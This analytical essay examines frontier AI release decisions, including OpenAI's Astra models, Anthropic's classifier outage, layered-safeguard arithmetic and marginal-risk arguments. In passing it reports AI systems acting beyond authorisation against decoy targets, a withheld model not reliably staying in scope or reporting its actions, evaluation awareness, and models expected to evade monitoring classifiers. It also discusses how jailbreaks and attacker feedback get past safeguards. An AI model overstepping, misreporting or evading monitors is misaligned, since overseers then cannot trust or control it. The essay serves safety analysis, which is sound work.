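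OpenAI's case for its safeguards covered both misuse and unauthorised action. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and restricted access provided further protection against misuse. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI built decoy targets modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release, though its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

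A year earlier, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had analysed what the framework's wording obliges OpenAI to do and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The Astra decision partly supports this conclusion. OpenAI took burdensome precautions, which a company bent on ignoring its framework would not have done. But it decided in August which work to stop and what counted as a sufficient standard, and the 2025 text would have allowed it to decide quite differently.

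### Releasing to fewer people

A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can still reduce risk by limiting who gets it. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June it released another model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its strongest cyber functions. The standard version refuses advanced requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access to those functions first, and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme was due to extend access to more people doing defensive work.

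Someone without access to a restricted model has to steal it or obtain an approved account to use it. By contrast, every ordinary Astra user is already using a model that has the dangerous skills, and only refusals and classifiers keep them from using those skills. The claim that few people can use Astra's strongest cyber functions therefore depends mostly on how well those safeguards work.

The simplest argument for a small release is that fewer people who might misuse the model get access to it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt something catastrophic. A release to 1,000 people would include 0.01 such people on average, while a release to ten million would include 100. Vetting should lower the first figure further. However, vetting does little to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative, which can happen even when the user means well. Trusted users may also get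 a version with fewer restrictions, so a dishonest employee or someone who steals an account could do more damage.

Limited access can also involve many people. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. A few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic's product for the American government does not use the classifiers and is open to people with the right security clearance and network access. Millions of people hold such clearances. Anthropic used to exempt whole organisations, but since November 2025 it has exempted only those employees of large organisations who can show that they need it.

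A small release also helps the developer find common problems, such as classifiers that block ordinary work, before it expands access, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If 1,000 testers use a model without any serious misuse, the 3/n rule from earlier puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.3 per cent of users. Among ten million users, that would still allow 30,000 cases. The testers also differ from later users because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. A trial without serious misuse is therefore weak evidence that a public release would be safe from catastrophic misuse, and running it for months with the same testers would add little.

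### Taking a model back

The remaining argument for a staged release is that the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close accounts, tighten the classifiers or withdraw the model if it learns that its hazard estimate was too low. A mistaken release therefore does less harm than it would if the decision were final.

How much limiting access reduces the risk depends on how fast the harm happens. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice and intervene. Astra needed less than two days to break through a browser's defences and adapt the attack to the official release. An attacker who got that far could keep the attack code after losing access to the model.

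OpenAI's framework tracks a type of harm most closely only if its effects would be immediate or if no feasible remedy exists. Withdrawing the model after such a disaster could prevent a second one, but not the first. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore a good reason to accept uncertainty about moderate or slow-moving harms, but a poor reason to accept it about the harms the frameworks mainly address.

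Developers that publish a model's weights can't recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can train away the refusals and run the model without classifiers. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, and the framework calls for testers to fine-tune such a model as an attacker might. The precautionary rule helps little here, since most of the safeguards it would add can be removed. The developer has to show instead that the model is not capable enough to cross the threshold, and that finding has to hold for as long as the copies exist. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, so a model judged to be just below the threshold at release could turn out to cross it a year later with the same weights.

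Theft would have a similar effect on a model whose developer never meant to publish it. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls for this reason. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At that speed, copying such large files would take a thief a long time, and Anthropic would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic thinks its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it does not extend this claim to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers, so the assumption that it could withdraw a model may not hold against them.

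### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at not giving up, but Jain said that a model that persists when a task gets difficult may also be more inclined to overstep.

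With Astra, OpenAI had already conceded that its models could be dangerous, and had called the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend, the main protection against unauthorised action. Astra's successor fell short on alignment, so the argument for release no longer held, and OpenAI withheld the model without citing a new capability threshold. This is how the rule should work once the case for release depends on the safeguards. Withholding the successor was probably also easier than withholding Astra would have been, because OpenAI already had a strong model on the market.

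Outside experts welcomed the decision but couldn't check it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the test results and the pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra met the same standard easily, barely or not at all.

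Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the cause. This matters more under the precautionary rule, because much of the decision now depends on tests of the model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness already makes those tests less reliable, and OpenAI saw more of it in the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

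## How much credit layered safeguards deserve

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on how much of the harm the safeguards will stop. Developers usually put several safeguards in series, an approach called defence in depth, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Multiplying the failure rates together gives a reassuringly small number. Chemical engineers have had rules for decades about when this multiplication is valid, and AI safeguards often don't meet the conditions it requires.

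### How process safety credits a layer

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis in the 1990s. It begins with one named scenario, such as a reactor that loses its cooling, overheats and bursts. Engineers estimate how often the cooling fails, list the safeguards that could prevent the burst, and assign each one a probability of failing when the plant needs it. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident. The reduction in risk that the calculation counts for a safeguard is its safeguard credit. To earn any, a safeguard has to meet three conditions:

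- It is independent, so it works no matter what started the trouble and whether or not the other safeguards have failed.
- It is effective against the named scenario, which means that it could stop that accident by itself and in time.
- It is auditable, so people can confirm from tests and records that it works as often as claimed.

Suppose the cooling fails once every ten years, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The expected frequency is

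0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year

or one in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the shutdown read the same temperature sensor, a faulty sensor disables both, and engineers credit only one of them. With credit for the shutdown alone, the estimate becomes one burst in 1,000 years, even though the plant is exactly the same.

Engineers estimate each safeguard's failure probability from maintenance records and regular tests, and they round it up. They seldom assume that even a skilled operator will fail less than one time in 10. AI developers have much shorter records, and both the models and the people trying to misuse them keep changing.

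### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose three AI safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once, as the faulty sensor does. Reliability engineers often allow for it with a "beta factor", the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If that share is a tenth, the common cause lets through 1 per cent of requests (a tenth of 10 per cent), and each layer misses another 9 per cent for reasons of its own. The total is then

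0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1 per cent

This is almost 11 times the figure for independent layers. If the layers always fail together, the second and third add nothing and 10 per cent gets through.

Adding more layers doesn't solve the problem:

| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
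| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

If a shared cause makes every layer fail together 1 per cent of the time, the developer can't get the overall failure rate below 1 per cent by adding more layers. Only removing the shared cause would lower it further.

A dependence this small can reverse a release decision. The model in the earlier example would add one harmful event a year without safeguards, and it needed safeguards that stop 99.5 per cent of such events. Three independent layers would meet that requirement by stopping 99.9 per cent, but if a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, the same layers stop only 98.9 per cent. The developer would have to show that no more than about 4 per cent of each layer's failures share a cause, which it can't do by testing each layer separately.

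Repeated attempts also erode the protection. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

If each attempt has a 1.1 per cent chance of success, at least one success is almost certain after enough independent attempts. In practice the attempts won't be independent. Repeating the same failed request helps less than this calculation implies, while learning from each failure helps more.

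### People who adapt

Unlike a failing cooling pump, a person trying to misuse a model can study the safeguards and change approach. This undermines the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, even when they share no faulty part.

Suppose nine in ten attempts are clumsy, and each of the three layers misses only 1 per cent of those. The remaining tenth are skilled, and each layer misses 91 per cent of those. Averaged over all attempts, each layer still misses 10 per cent:

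0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1

But the share that gets past all three is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 per cent

which is 75 times what the developer would get by multiplying the three averages. The layers fail together because the same requests are hard for all of them. If the clumsy attackers then learn from the skilled ones, the averages rise too, and in the worst case about three quarters of attempts get through.

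Layered safeguards give less protection when attackers can tell which layer stopped them. If three layers each independently miss 10 per cent of attempts, an attacker who has to get past all three in a single attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average. That number falls to about 30 if the attacker can use the feedback to solve the layers one at a time.

AI safeguards are probably more alike than the safeguards in a chemical plant. Anthropic's internal monitors, for example, are Claude models that check the work of other Claude models. Similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, although nobody outside the company can say how often this happens.

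### Anthropic's argument on known weapons

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contains the most detailed public argument of this kind. It addresses the risk that individuals or small groups with modest resources could use Claude to make a known chemical or biological weapon, which Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible". Anthropic conceded that its more capable models might already have passed the relevant capability threshold, so this rating depended much more on safeguards than its rating for novel weapons did.

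The argument starts from the premise that a non-expert would need weeks or months of help. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. One that works only briefly, or makes the model noticeably worse, would be of little use in such a long project. Anthropic therefore worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on the whole range of weapons questions and leave the answers accurate and detailed.

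Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone needs 30 useful answers and each request independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. They would have to send about 30,000 requests, and each blocked request would give the developer a chance to notice them. With a universal jailbreak, 30 requests might be enough. Anthropic's argument therefore depends mainly on how often such a jailbreak is available.

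Anthropic described five main safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does | Evidence in February 2026 | What Anthropic conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones | No publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025 | Fixing the jailbreaks that testers found privately took longer than it had hoped |
| Vetted access | Limits who can use models without the classifiers | Manual vetting, security requirements and monitoring of approved users | Abuse of an exemption was unlikely but "not implausible", and it expected to grant more |
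| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak | More than 100 active participants a month on average | The scheme would lose value if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere |
| Threat intelligence | Searches hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | No universal jailbreaks found there | There may have been none, or the searchers may not have reached the right places |
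| Weight security | Makes the model's weights hard to steal | More than 100 security controls | It excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from its claim |

Multiplying the five failure rates would be a mistake because the safeguards aren't five layers in series. The classifiers don't apply to a thief who has the weights or a customer with an exemption. The bug bounty and the threat intelligence help Anthropic find faults in the classifiers but don't block anyone, so in process-safety terms they are part of the audit.

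Someone trying to misuse a model through an ordinary account must get past both the classifiers and the model's training to refuse. Anthropic acknowledged that widely known jailbreaks can overcome refusal training in most current AI models, so refusals deserve little credit against a determined person. An ordinary account is the most likely route to harm, and nearly all the credit for blocking it therefore goes to the classifiers.

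The evidence for the classifiers was fairly good. A safeguards report Anthropic published in May 2025 drew on human red-teaming, automated evaluations and tests of how quickly the company could respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic has changed the classifiers repeatedly since then, partly to make them cheaper to run. It generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change, as a process engineer would expect when a safety system is altered.

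Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 per cent of days. In February it knew of none that had been available in more than six months. If each of 180 days counted as an independent trial, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at about 1.7 per cent of days, well below what Anthropic had expected. The true bound is looser, because one jailbreak can stay available for weeks and Anthropic can count only those it hears about. Anthropic also claimed that most jailbreaks make the model less capable, but it based this on what it called limited testing.

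The bug bounty may have missed some jailbreaks as well. In his commentary on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what attackers could find.

Anthropic also conceded that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, because the results had not been actionable enough. Yet an attacker who needs months of help leaves many conversations to check, which helps a developer only if it checks them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity blogger's analysis, describes how the company was moving by August towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models so that it could detect patterns across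 many requests. Anthropic had already caught several attackers using stolen customer accounts only by looking across requests in this way.

### If a short burst of help is enough

Anthropic said its least certain premise concerned whether a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. If that could happen, it still expected the safeguards to reduce the risk meaningfully, but it had less confidence in them.

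The availability figure shows how much less protection there would be. Suppose a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, at random. Someone who needs help every day for months would be stuck most of the time. The chance that at least one day in a given month is open, however, is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent

The classifiers would then only briefly delay someone who needs a jailbreak for just one day. Even if one were available on only 1.7 per cent of days, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be about 40 per cent. The remaining protection would come from worse answers, from people failing to find or use the jailbreak, and from the difficulty of making a weapon.

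Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that sustained help adds more risk than a single conversation, but thinks one conversation could still help substantially, because a group might lack only one or a few of the things it needs. By August Anthropic was arguing that the models' poor strategic judgement made a single interaction unlikely to achieve much. Mowshowitz replies that the group might be missing only tactical advice or specific knowledge.

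His objection is good, because an average non-expert may need months of help, while a group that is nearly ready needs much less. Such groups are presumably far rarer, so Anthropic's premise could still be right about most of the risk. But the premise does not justify giving safeguards the same credit in every scenario. A developer could assess the two cases separately, giving the classifiers full credit against long projects and much less against short ones.

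### Eleven months without classifiers

The August Risk Report disclosed a failure that none of this reasoning covered. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of this contractor traffic until April 2026. The Next Web reports that the traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

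The cause was a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged many vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

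This traffic nominally had three layers of protection: blocking, review of flagged conversations and vetting of users. Blocking and review were not independent, because one flag disabled both. The vetting was not effective against the scenario, and with logging off, routine review couldn't reveal that anything was wrong. The arrangement therefore failed all three conditions for safeguard credit. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Such a goal is meant to exclude faults like a single flag that turns off both prevention and detection.

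In February Anthropic had said that if the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests, it would treat the outage as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak available, only worse. It expected such events to be rare. By that standard, the contractor platforms had been exposed every day for about nine months when the report came out, compared with an allowance of one day in five to ten. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. The tests didn't cover the contractor platforms, and the company later wrote that it had not considered them "as a risk surface".

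A simple formula shows what a gap like this does to a layer that everyone assumes is always on. Let q be the share of dangerous requests the layer misses when it is working, and u the share that arrive where it isn't running. The total share that gets through is

(1 − u) × q + u

| Share of dangerous requests arriving where the layer is off | Gets through if the layer misses 1% | Gets through if the layer misses 0.1% |
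|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

A small gap matters more as the classifier improves. If a tenth of dangerous requests arrive through the gap, making the classifier ten times as accurate hardly changes the result. The contractors' share of all traffic doesn't measure that fraction, because anyone who knew about the gap would have had a reason to concentrate their requests there. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone told him they had got round the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than defeated them with a jailbreak.

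### What the gap did to the risk rating

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors wrote during the affected period for signs of harm, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

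This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has gaps. Staff read only conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how many dangerous ones the model missed. Staff also found no problems in a sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations, but by the 3/n rule, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still have one. Red-teaming conversations are the hardest to judge, because red-teamers ask for dangerous content as part of their job.

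Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reason and the February argument both assume that one short conversation cannot be enough. If it can, both the original credit for the classifiers and the reassurance about their absence become weaker.

Anthropic revised the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", and it now calls the current risk low but not negligible. Neither rating has a number, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk was twice or 50 times its earlier estimate. The revision still sets a useful precedent, because few developers have publicly corrected a safety assessment after making the decision it supported.

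Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" exist, which is a reason to give every safeguard less credit, including those that worked. The same report described a second incident. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an access key they weren't supposed to have. For about two weeks the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and believes the risk of weapons misuse was low. But those 90 minutes don't include the time before the outsider's report, and neither Anthropic's classifiers nor its routine monitoring had detected the problem.

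### Rules for giving credit

These cases suggest some rules that developers could adopt now, the most important of which is to test all the layers together against the same attempts and give credit for the combined result. Showing that the combined safeguards let through less than 0.1 per cent of attempts would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. The attempts should come from people skilled enough to represent the attackers who matter, because thousands of unskilled attempts would mostly measure how well the safeguards stop unskilled attackers.

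Combined tests also show when one safeguard weakens another. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a first stage that flags suspicious behaviour by its models and a second that removes false alarms. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If the first stage caught 91 per cent of attacks, as one monitor did in an early pilot, and the second kept fewer than half of those, people would see less than 46 per cent of attacks, while a test of the first stage alone would still show 91 per cent.

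Developers should also measure how much of the time, and on how much of the traffic, each safeguard is actually running. If a safeguard fails silently at a constant rate, it stays broken until the next test, which is half a testing interval later on average. The fraction of time it is out of action is therefore roughly

failures per year × years between tests / 2

A safeguard that fails silently once in ten years on average will be off about 0.4 per cent of the time if it is tested monthly, and 5 per cent if it is tested yearly. A safeguard that nobody tests after installation can stay off indefinitely. The developer also needs a complete list of the places where people or software can reach the model, since it can't test the classifiers on a platform it has forgotten.

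Monitoring a small sample of a model's actions can deserve credit as a safeguard against persistent bad behaviour, but almost none against a single disastrous act. The cybersecurity blogger's analysis notes that Anthropic sampled only 0.2 per cent of one kind of internal traffic in which models use tools. All the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating for misaligned models happened in that traffic. If Anthropic sampled each action separately and its monitor caught 91 per cent of the harmful actions it checked, it would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of catching a single harmful action and an 84 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 such actions.

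Untested safeguards should get little or no credit in the risk estimate a developer compares with its limit. Process engineers give no credit to a safeguard they can't audit. A developer could go further and cap the total credit for its safeguards until it has evidence about how often they fail from a shared cause. If it can't show that fewer than a tenth of failures have a common cause, and its best layer misses 10 per cent of cases, it shouldn't claim that all the layers together stop more than 99 per cent.

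Finally, credit should lapse when the scenario changes, so evidence that older classifiers stopped novices earns no credit against experts. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The company thought those models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models, so it has added safeguards that restrict a much wider range of research.

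The same news report mentions a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The case shows that the safeguards can stop a realistic request, but we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of blocked requests, because it may omit the ones that got through.

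### Safeguards without a number

One reasonable argument against making everything depend on measured credit is that a safeguard can help even if nobody knows how much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects its models to be able to evade its internal classifiers when it matters most, but he still values the classifiers because "every little bit helps". Nuclear regulators similarly require designers to preserve defence in depth even when a risk calculation suggests that less would be enough. If unmeasured safeguards received no credit, a developer might drop them and spend the money on whatever is easiest to test.

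Unmeasured safeguards are most valuable against completeness uncertainty, the possibility that the analysis missed a hazard. Someone checking old conversations for odd patterns might notice a route to harm that no scenario included, and nobody could have calculated that benefit beforehand. Anthropic de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable. That may have been sensible for the threats it had listed, but it also weakened one way of discovering others.

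But extra safeguards use computing power, block legitimate work and generate alarms that people learn to ignore. A team may also check its own layer less carefully if it believes that three others provide backup.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can keep every layer that plausibly helps but count only the tested ones when judging whether a model meets its risk limit. It can treat the rest as a safety margin of unknown size. If the model meets the limit only if the developer counts the untested layers too, the developer should test them before release or reduce the risk another way.

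## Arguments from comparative risk and from benefit

A developer that can't show that its model is harmless, or that its safeguards are reliable, may still argue for release. It can claim that the model adds little to the risk that other models and tools already pose, or that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

### Why a difference can be easier to estimate

The marginal-risk argument is simplest when the same help is already freely available. If anyone can download a model that explains a dangerous procedure, a second developer protects almost no one by withholding an equally capable model. The argument also seems to avoid the worst uncertainties, because a developer can compare two models without knowing how many people want to build a weapon.

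This works when the two estimates share their errors. If each has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the difference is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is less than half of σ, the standard deviation of each estimate. With no correlation, it is 1.4 times σ, so the difference is less certain than either estimate alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it equals σ.

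In Anthropic's trial on planning a biological weapon, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than the group with Claude Sonnet 4. The uncertainty in that difference is plus or minus 17 points if the chance errors in the two groups were independent. Comparing the groups does, however, cancel some faults that affect both, such as the gap between planning on paper and working in a laboratory.

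A comparison can also leave the most important unknown unresolved. In the invented example from earlier, attackers make 0.5 attempts a year, and their chance of success without AI is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Suppose a rival's model already multiplies that chance by 1.4, and a new model would multiply it by 1.5. The new model then increases successful attacks by about 7 per cent, whatever the unaided chance is. But the number of successful attacks it adds is 0.5 × the unaided chance × 0.1, which ranges from 0.00005 to 0.005 a year. The top of that range uses up the whole limit of 0.005. A developer therefore needs to know the baseline rate of successful attacks before taking reassurance from the 7 per cent figure.

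### How small additions become a large total

Suppose ten developers each follow a rule that allows them to release a model if it adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk from everything already available. The risk starts at 0.004 attacks a year, and society's limit is 0.005.

| Releases so far | Attacks per year | Added by the latest release | Against a limit of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | – | Within |
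| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | Within |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | Within |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0005 | Over |
| 10 | 0.0104 | 0.0009 | More than double |

The third release takes the total over the limit, and after the tenth the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. No developer has broken its rule, because each one counts the earlier additions as part of the baseline.

Drug trials have the same problem. A company can sometimes win approval by showing that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each later company compares its drug with the last one approved, the drugs can get slightly worse each time, until one is barely better than a placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep, and the usual remedy is to compare each new drug with a treatment whose effect is well established.

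AI developers could use fixed baselines too, and some already do in their capability thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic compares how far a team could get towards a novel weapon with how far it could have got using the best AI models of 2023. A release decision that relies on marginal risk also needs a fixed baseline, because otherwise each release changes the baseline for the next.

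The marginal risks of individual models may not add up to the total risk. Suppose two developers offer equally dangerous models and attackers would use either. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers switch to the other, so each developer can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, even though attacks would fall if both withdrew.

An exact copy of an existing model, with equally good safeguards, can also add risk by giving attackers another place to look for a gap. Suppose each developer's model has a usable jailbreak on 10 per cent of days, independently of the others. With one model on the market, attackers have an opening on 10 per cent of days. With ten, they have one on

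1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

The tenth developer adds only about 4 percentage points, less than half of what the first added, although its safeguards are just as good.

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the baseline includes only resources that nobody can withdraw, such as textbooks and models whose weights are already public. A model that a rival runs on its own computers is a weaker justification, because the rival could restrict access to it at any time.

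### Clauses on rivals' behaviour

Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. Its February 2026 Risk Report defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's own. The absolute measure deals with the problem of the ten developers, because a company can't lower it by citing the risk from its rivals' systems. The industry's actual total risk can differ from this measure because it depends on how careful the rivals are.

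Anthropic's policy attaches conditions to the marginal argument. The company promises to publish more of its reasoning if it judges the absolute risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of what others are doing. It has to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These are good conditions, but Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high enough to trigger them. In February it rated every risk low, so it did not have to meet them.

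OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its minimum standard then depends on whichever developer is. The condition on overall risk considers only the marginal effect of each change, so a series of changes could add up in the way the table shows.

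Other companies have similar provisions. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its strictest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that was only as dangerous as an existing rival might not reach it. In their December 2025 review of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could gradually weaken standards across companies. They argue that an explicit limit on risk would at least make the weakening visible.

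### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the company's original explanation that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, omits that commitment.

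The old pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a 2023 clause about an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that version, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker requirements and promises to go further if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

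Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- No competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

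Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is level with Anthropic. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, so its promises mainly cover the cases where they are easiest to keep.

These situations may now be close. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

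Anthropic has softened the change a little since February. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. Neither statement specifies a condition under which Anthropic must pause.

### Was the change justified?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the new policy when it announced it. Its tests had left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show that the risk was low or persuade anyone else that it was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as the strictest security standard proposed by RAND, a research institute, which RAND itself called "currently not possible".

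A collective action problem underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

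How far this justifies dropping the pledge depends on how much a pause would hurt the company. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September and stayed at the frontier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of Mythos among the costly decisions his company has made for safety. Both companies still had strong models to sell, so these cases are poor evidence that a company could survive an indefinite pause, but they suggest that Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to shorter pauses.

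Williams and Freund think that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas reporting that the risk is too high while carrying on would provoke much less reaction. They also argue that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. They add that Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

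They still ended up more positive than they began. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach. But he thinks Anthropic has given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

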